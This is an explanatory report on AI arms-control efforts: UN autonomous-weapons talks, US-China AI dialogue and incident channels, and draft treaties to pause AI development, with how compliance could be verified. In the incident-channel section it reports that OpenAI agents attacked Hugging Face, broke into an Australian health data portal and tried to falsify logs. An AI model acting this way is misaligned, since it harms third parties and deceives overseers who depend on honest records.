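China's support for a ban commits it to little. In papers it submitted in 2018 and 2022, China called autonomous weapons unacceptable only if they met several conditions at once, including that people cannot stop them after launch and that they can learn in ways their makers did not expect. Few generals would want such a weapon, and one that people could stop after launch would stay legal. India was one of the few countries that voted against a UN resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023.

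Each of the 2026 sessions produced weaker language. In September, American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending an expert report and removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*. In October, 163 states in a UN committee backed a call to negotiate a legal instrument, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). A group of seven countries, not led by any large military power, then proposed to open treaty negotiations at the convention's review conference in Geneva, which began on 16 November.

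On the first day of the UN weapons talks, Russia objected to the presence of observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, according to EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026). *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the draft changed on the last night. At about two in the morning on 21 November, governments would still "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions" under the draft. Russia rejected both terms. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone. Governments now have two years to elaborate an instrument by consensus, and their experts will recommend whether to make it binding.

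Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and he blames both powers. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary, reports that diplomats in the room told The Guardian that Russia had deliberately obstructed the talks while the Americans looked for a text everyone could accept. These accounts are compatible, because the United States wanted a non-binding process and got one without having to use its own veto. Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey, which all develop AI weapons, also preferred a non-binding agreement.

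About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. They could write a treaty without the objectors, as supporters of a ban on cluster bombs did in 2008. The United States, Russia, China and India never joined that ban. It still had some effect, since the last American maker stopped production in 2016. But in 2023 the United States gave Ukraine cluster shells from its stocks.

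### American and Chinese talks from 2024 to September 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first formal meeting on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American technology controls. The two sides issued no joint statement and set no date for another meeting.

In November 2024, in Lima, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the commitment. The United States had made a broader commitment with Britain and France in 2022, which also covered the actions that inform such a decision. The Lima agreement does not rule out AI in early-warning systems, where a mistake could persuade a leader that an attack had begun. It also does not include Russia, which has the largest nuclear arsenal.

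Little followed until Trump visited Beijing in May 2026 and agreed with Xi to open an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would set up a "protocol", above all to keep powerful models from "non-state actors", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. The two governments can agree on this more easily than on their own programmes, because neither wants criminals or terrorists to have such models.

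At their September summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed on the dialogue's next meeting and on a channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts:

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
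| Next meeting | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The American and Chinese statements match in substance, which is a good sign that both governments meant what they said. The White House also said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese text did not use it. Both governments also said they would speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

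Bessent has said the talks could cover the threats of uncontrollable AI agents and of cyber and biological weapons spreading to non-state groups. In a speech on 10 November, quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), he said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. China's foreign ministry endorsed the dialogue but said it wanted the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

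### What an incident channel would need

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, but OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. An OpenAI agent also broke into an Australian government health data portal. If either target had been Chinese, officials in Beijing might have spent a week investigating an attack from American computers that nobody in Washington could explain. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says it is unclear how either government would convince the other that such an intrusion was not deliberate.

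A government can give a warning only if it knows about the accident. Paul Triolo, the analyst who thinks American policy created the AI race, told VOA that both countries would first need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents at home. The American rules are incomplete. California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours. Both laws send the reports to state officials, who do not run foreign policy. California also counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, so a developer may not have to report an agent that breaks into a foreign government's website but hurts no one. Since November 2025 China has required companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents, some within an hour, but those rules mainly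 concern attacks on a company's own systems.

The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents call for a warning. Triolo expects the trigger to be an autonomous agent that gains unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the focus to be serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A break-in like the Australian one would meet Triolo's threshold but might not meet Chan's. A low threshold would produce more calls, each of which might reveal something about a company's security to a rival. With a high threshold, a government might discover an unreported intrusion and assume the worst. The lower threshold seems better for any agent that enters a government or military network, even if it does no damage, because the purpose of the warnings is to prevent misunderstanding.

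Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. Outsiders would find it hard to tell the two apart, because a government that had ordered an attack could call it an accident. A warning would be more convincing with evidence, such as the agent's logs. But the agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to falsify logs, and genuine logs might reveal how an unreleased model works. Triolo thinks that how long the channel lasts depends on how well it protects sensitive information.

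Each side also needs someone to answer. Triolo suggests technical staff in existing AI safety institutes or new regulatory bodies. On the American side this could be CAISI. China's nearest equivalent, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of universities and research institutes, so the two governments would have to decide who represents China. For an incident that touches nuclear command systems, Sisson wants the message to reach both leaders quickly, but a telephone line does not guarantee this. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call with China's defence minister, and Beijing refused.

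The September texts settled none of these points. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, thinks the summit's modest results may be close to the most the two countries can agree on for now. He said cooperation is harder because China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. He still thinks talks could help both governments understand the risks. Sisson, who expected no breakthrough in November, thinks even a modest agreement could be a basis for later ones.

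### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, three days after Washington extended its chip controls to rented computing power. The next day Bessent told the television channel CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes three versions of the promise from the same interview:

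- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
- AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

The first version covers every military decision, down to a drone's choice of target, and would go further than Directive 3000.09. The other two cover only major actions, in which armies already keep people involved. Under the last version, people would have to take part in launching an operation but could leave the rest to machines.

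The Chinese account is vaguer. Xinhua, the state news agency, said Xi had told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). That sentence does not mention armies. In the Chinese foreign ministry's account, Trump called for cooperation on super intelligence, but the account describes no specific mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). At the weapons talks in Geneva that week, American delegates said only that the leaders had discussed human control.

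No written statement from the meeting includes the promise, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither government has explained how it will work. Xi may have agreed to it in conversation, or Bessent may have reported a general remark as a specific commitment. Without a text, other governments cannot tell which happened. The Lima statement on nuclear weapons is firmer evidence of agreement because both sides published it.

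The leaders' meeting also seems to have replaced the November round of the dialogue, since neither government has announced a separate session of officials. The two governments' next opportunity to put an agreement in writing is the G20 summit of large economies, which the United States hosts in Miami in December.

### Global rules or bilateral talks

In his speech at the APEC summit, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" super intelligence. He called the technology "almost completely good", with some bad elements that need watching. The same day, Xi asked for the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks. At a conference in Shanghai in July, Xi had called for shared international rules and technical standards.

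Xi sounds more willing to accept limits, but his position also suits China's interests. International rules that slowed the most advanced companies would mostly slow American ones, and China would have more influence over rules written at the United Nations than over those written in Washington. Trump's position allows bilateral arrangements that do not restrict American companies, such as a warning channel or a promise about military operations that both armies already keep.

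Chan thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes it easier for him to approve talks. If so, a Chinese model that matched the American ones could end his interest in talks just when the two countries had the most to discuss. Chan considers an AI arms-control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin did promise in Shenzhen to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks, which could extend the Lima commitment to Russia. However, their declaration contained no new arms-control agreement.

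### Which promises could be checked

The promises differ in how easily another government could find out whether they are being kept:

| Promise | Legal force | Could a rival check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment over autonomous weapons (Directive 3000.09) | Binds American forces until the Pentagon changes it | No, though Congress can ask for records |
| Responsible military use (Political Declaration) | None | Partly, from the policies that governments publish |
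| Human control of nuclear launch (Lima, 2024) | None | No, without access to secret command systems |
| Warnings of AI incidents (September 2026) | None | Partly, through test calls and by tracing attacks |
| Exchange of testing methods (expected, November 2026) | None | Yes, since each side sees what it receives |
| Human involvement in major military action (Shenzhen) | None, and no text | No |

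The United States and the Soviet Union could verify the missile limits of 1972 because satellites could photograph missile silos. Limits on autonomous weapons would be harder to verify, because a drone looks the same from above whether an operator or a program chooses its target, and a software update can quickly change one kind into the other. Inspectors could read a weapon's records after an attack, but the army that used the weapon would hold those records and could alter them.

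A promise that nobody can check may still hold if each side has its own reasons to keep it. The nuclear commitment is probably like this, because few leaders would want a machine to be able to start a nuclear war without them. The temptation to let machines decide is greater in conventional combat, where jamming can cut the link between a drone and its operator, and waiting for approval takes time. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the Chinese army wants AI so that it can decide faster than its enemies. He warned that unless governments define which decisions people must make, commanders under pressure may follow the machine.

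The American campaign against Iran in 2026 shows how little the Shenzhen promise might require. American forces, which used AI to help find targets, struck more than 1,000 of them on the first day of the war, Antena 3 reported. That is about one every 86 seconds. If a president orders such a campaign, a human has been involved in launching it, even if nobody looks closely at any of the targets.

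## Draft treaties to limit AI development, and how compliance would be checked

The promise that Bessent reported from Shenzhen has no text and no inspectors. Researchers outside government have drafted agreements that would have both and would also limit AI development itself. No government has yet agreed to such limits.

The most detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes postponing superintelligence until developers can build it safely, which might take decades. Scher and colleagues think the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but concede that governments do not want to.

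### The draft agreement of 2025

The United States and China would join first and form an Executive Council, which could later admit other powerful states. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts their shares of the world's AI computing capacity at roughly 75 and 15 percent. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A joint pause by only the two countries might last a couple of years before another country caught up.

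They therefore want every country to join. Members would get security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted work. States that stayed out could not buy AI chips or the equipment to make them, and might face sanctions and visa bans. If these measures failed, the coalition would disrupt those states' attempts to build superintelligence.

The limits on training depend on how many arithmetic operations a training run uses in total, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations):

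| Size of the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

Training DeepSeek's R1, a leading Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the upper limit proposed by Scher and colleagues. Nobody could legally train a new model on that scale, although people could keep using the models they already had. The group chose low limits because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous.

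Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored data centre. This rule supports the limit on training because 16 H100s, at 40 percent of their peak speed, perform about 6.3 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and would need five years to reach 10²⁴ operations.

A limit on compute weakens as training methods improve. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, then after four years a legal training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match a run of 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. Members would therefore also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify.

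Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead, that inspections could leak secrets, and that the world would lose some of AI's benefits. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10 percent risk of extinction intolerable. Someone who expects safety research to keep up with AI would probably not accept them.

### Plan A and Amodei's third step

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) would pause development much later. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) summarises the plan as one in which the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. During the pause, each country declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and companies train models only in audited clusters. Each country also opens its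 research to the other.

The two plans differ over how capable AI can safely become before a pause. Scher and colleagues want to stop development before AI can automate AI research, because such a system might quickly build another that nobody could control. Plan A lets both countries go past that point, which would give safety researchers much better models to study. But a country that broke the agreement in 2036 would start much closer to superintelligence.

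Dario Amodei's essays leave more of the terms open. The third step of his plan is coordination with authoritarian governments, and The Indian Express describes a series of possible agreements, from narrow to ambitious:

1. A ban on using AI to help make biological weapons.
2. Tests of powerful models before release, for hacking, biological and alignment risks.
3. A "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.
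4. A full global pause, which Amodei thinks unlikely because governments would struggle to verify it.

A more ambitious agreement may be easier to check than a modest one. Foreign testers can already question a published model about biological weapons, but they cannot examine one that an army keeps to itself. The 1972 convention on biological weapons, which has no inspectors, has the same weakness. To enforce a limit on the speed of AI development, inspectors would have to judge how fast a company's unreleased models were improving and how much of the work AI had done. A full pause might be easier to check because any large training run would breach it. Acheson and Lilienthal made a similar argument in 1946 for banning national nuclear plants. But a government would also gain more by breaking a pause than by breaking a speed limit.

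In June, Amodei told ABC that every relevant developer would have to join a pause, including those in rival countries, and that "we should be willing to at least try", according to 6abc's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls for stronger regulation of AI*. He doubted that China would act responsibly. He now wants the United States to widen its lead over the next three to five years, which he thinks would leave more room to negotiate, even though he fears that AI agents could take over the internet within a year.

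In *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, Shultz (2026) objects that Amodei is inflaming relations with the country whose help the United States most needs. He also says Amodei implies, without evidence, that people in China do not care about losing control of AI. Amodei's November essay still supports both safety talks with China and "holding the line on export controls".

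### What another government could observe

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, and outsiders can observe some of this:

| What inspectors observe | What it tells them | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| New chips, from factory and sales records | How many exist and who bought them | What the owners do with them |
| Large data centres, from intelligence and visits | Where they are and roughly how big | What work goes on inside |
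| Power use | How much computing is probably under way | The purpose of the computing |
| Declared training runs, from records and inspectors on site | The size of the run and how it was done | Whether there are undeclared runs |

Sales records and inspections are more useful together. If factories have sold a country a million chips and inspectors can find only 900,000, its government has to account for the other 100,000. The count would have to be very accurate, as with the plutonium at Barnwell. An error of 1 percent in a million chips is 10,000 chips, nearly five times as many as DeepSeek used to train V3. Chips sold before tracking began would be harder to count accurately. Scher and colleagues propose looking for them with help from police, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers.

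Inspectors would also need to know whether chips in a monitored data centre were training a new model or running an old one. At first they would need continuous physical access. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant devices on the chips could later do some of the checking, which would mean fewer visits and more permitted uses.

A group of researchers proposed that factories stop making chips that can train frontier models and make only chips designed to run approved ones. Owners would gradually retire the old chips. Members of the group call this a "hardwired pause" in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*. The small number of suppliers makes this plausible. ASML, for example, gets the mirrors for its EUV machines from a single German company, Zeiss. But the suppliers would have to agree to stop making some of their most profitable products.

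Continuations' blog post *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes a much simpler idea, a US-China limit on the gigawatts of new data centres. Governments could check this more easily than the contents of a training run. The limit would slow AI without stopping it, since companies could still train in existing data centres and install more efficient chips.

### Why research is harder to observe

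Chip controls would do little to stop researchers from developing better methods on a small number of chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the methods used in two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of the methods with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no way to find every group of chips that small. But ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large models, so researchers who want to advance the frontier eventually need more computing power, which is easier to notice.

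The number of people to monitor is also limited, since Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers matter for frontier AI. He guesses that banning the research would reduce the effort going into it to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, because most people and investors obey the law, but he calls this figure speculative.

Scher lists 28 measures, five of which are not verification in the usual sense, such as educating researchers. Eight concern secret projects, twelve concern organisations that have declared themselves, five concern the use of declared chips, and three are meant to stop dangerous models and methods from spreading. Several have precedents:

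- **Rewards for whistleblowers.** The American financial regulator, the SEC, pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could also offer asylum to informants and their families.
- **Resident inspectors.** The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept inspectors at every American nuclear power station since 1978.
- **Visits at short notice.** The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand an inspection of any site in another member state. No member has yet used this right.
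- **Automated code review.** An AI system would read a company's code and report only suspected breaches, so human inspectors would not see trade secrets. Both governments would first have to trust the reviewing system.

Scher ranks whistleblowers first among ways to detect secret projects. The Soviet biological weapons programme, which a defector exposed, supports that choice. But he fled 17 years after the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature, and violations of an AI agreement would have to be found sooner.

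AI may soon do much of the research itself, and copies of an AI system are harder to find than human researchers, especially if the system can run on an ordinary computer. But constantly monitoring an AI system raises fewer legal and moral objections than doing the same to people. In the United States, a ban on publishing research would raise the same free-speech problem as the encryption rules in Bernstein's case.

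### When rivals accept inspection

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that inspectors have to see enough to confirm compliance, but not so much that they endanger the country they inspect. An agreement is possible only if some level of inspection meets both conditions. Khrushchev's fear of inspectors helped prevent a complete ban on nuclear tests. Satellites were enough to check compliance with the SALT I nuclear arms agreements.

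Inspections under an AI treaty could expose information that countries want to keep secret. An enemy could use a list of data centres to choose targets in a war. Anyone who can read training code may learn how to build the model, and a Chinese data centre might contain smuggled chips or military work that Beijing does not want to disclose. The country with weaker AI might fear revealing that it is behind, and the country with stronger AI would have more secrets to lose. Devices or software that report only whether a rule has been broken could help both countries protect this information.

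In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add two questions about any technology that governments want to limit: how easily an inspector can tell military from civilian use, and how widely armies and the civilian economy use the technology. If the uses look alike, inspectors have to look closely. If the technology is also widespread, close inspection exposes much that has nothing to do with the agreement. An intercontinental missile causes neither problem, since it looks like a weapon and few civilian businesses depend on it.

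The same chips can run a shop's chatbot or choose targets for an army, and businesses, hospitals and intelligence agencies may share a data centre. This overlap is a serious obstacle to an agreement that limits only military AI.

The 2025 draft avoids part of the problem by limiting all large training runs, whatever their purpose. Inspectors would not have to determine whether a model was meant for military use, but civilian companies would face the restrictions too. The hardwired pause would replace the distinction between military and civilian models with one that experts might be able to check by examining a chip. Neither proposal would prevent an existing model from being used in a weapon.

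### How growing compute puts an agreement under strain

If the United States and China stopped improving their models but kept building data centres, the gap in ability would stay the same. But the longer the pause lasted, the faster the country that was behind could close the gap by secretly resuming development, because it would have more chips. Gan calculates how long two governments would be willing to pay for enough monitoring to prevent this.

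In his main example the follower starts six months behind, and compute doubles every six months. Each government values survival at 1 and strategic control at 4, and expects half of that control unless one side gains a decisive advantage. Pausing costs 0.2 and developing AI costs 0.8. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. These are the results for either country before it pays for monitoring:

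| Outcome for one country | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It advances and the rival does not respond | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both advance | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It pauses and the rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so each country would cheat if nobody were watching. Undetected cheating has a payoff of 3.2, compared with 2.5 for honest cooperation. If the other country discovers the cheating in time, it restarts its own programme and the cheater's payoff falls to 1.0. With a probability *q* of discovery in time, the expected payoff from cheating is 3.2 − 2.2*q*, which is lower than the payoff from cooperation when *q* is above about 32 percent.

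Monitoring must find a breach before the follower catches up. If it finds breaches at an average rate of *m* a month, the chance of finding one within *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). For a 32 percent chance, *mw* must be 0.383. Monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27*m*, and cooperation yields 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will accept an *m* above 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.0556. The follower must therefore take at least 0.383 ÷ 0.0556, or 6.89 months, to catch up.

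| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

The catch-up time falls below 6.89 months after 18.9 months of pause. Plan A's pause is more than three times as long. The exact date means little, since Gan says no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and control. His variations are more useful because they show what the date depends on:

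| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation pays |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both sides do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

Cheap monitoring matters a great deal here, which supports the Institute for Progress's recommendation that the United States develop verification technology before it decides whether to slow AI down. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, also proposes using the government's dialogue with China to prepare ways of checking an agreement.

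The last row of the table supports Amodei's wish to limit China's supply of chips, since a follower with equal compute could catch up in 4.4 months. But in the same model, a stronger American position could also backfire. If the leader expected 55 percent of the control after an open race instead of half, the follower would gain less from cooperating, and the agreement would last only until month 10.8. Chip controls could therefore give China more reason to cheat, even though the United States would have more time to respond.

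In Gan's example, a 32 percent chance of discovery is enough to make cheating unattractive, but a country that cheated anyway would go undetected 68 percent of the time. Raising the chance of discovery to 90 percent would take about six times as much monitoring. That much monitoring would cost 5.2 at the start of the pause, more than three times what the agreement is worth to either country. Gan counts only the money and effort spent on monitoring, not the danger of exposure that Coe and Vaynman describe.

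The threat to restart must also be believable. In one version of Gan's model, a race at the start of the pause carries an 80 percent risk of catastrophe. A government that discovered cheating would then rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat would deter nobody. After about six months of safety research, the risk would have fallen enough to make the threat believable, but governments would benefit from cooperating only until month 10.4.

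In Gan's model, the follower's catch-up time shrinks only because compute keeps growing. An agreement that stopped production of training chips, as the hardwired pause would, could largely prevent this. Better training methods could still shorten the catch-up time, which is another reason for the research limits in the 2025 draft.

### Hidden sites, cheaper training and force

Critics of a treaty worry that a government could keep a secret data centre. The hardwired pause proposal accepts that inspectors may never find someone training a small model on one computer. But it argues that going well beyond current frontier models would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and that the country would have to deceive the world throughout. This is a good reply for models more powerful than today's, but it is less convincing for the 2025 draft, whose upper limit is below the size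 of existing models, so inspectors would have to find much smaller sites.

More efficient training is a harder problem. Governments could lower the limits as methods improved, but each reduction would affect more people. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, the upper limit would have to fall from 10²⁴ to about 10²¹ FLOP within ten years to keep equally capable models illegal. That is below the level at which the draft now requires any approval, and many university projects could need permission. The researchers who proposed the hardwired pause think it could last a decade or more, depending on how fast training becomes more efficient. A treaty would therefore give safety researchers more time but would not prevent superintelligence permanently.

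The most serious objection is that disrupting AI development in a country that ignored sanctions could mean a cyber-attack or an air strike on a data centre. The attackers might be mistaken about what was inside, or the country might retaliate. Supporters can reply that the coalition would seldom need force, because a small country cannot build frontier AI without chips that the coalition controls. They can also point out that an AI race carries its own risk of war.

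That reply does not cover the United States and China. Both have nuclear weapons, so neither could safely bomb the other's data centres, and the main penalty for a large breach would be the end of the agreement and a return to the race. Gan's model uses this penalty, which deters cheating only if both governments prefer the agreement to a race and each can detect cheating early enough to respond.
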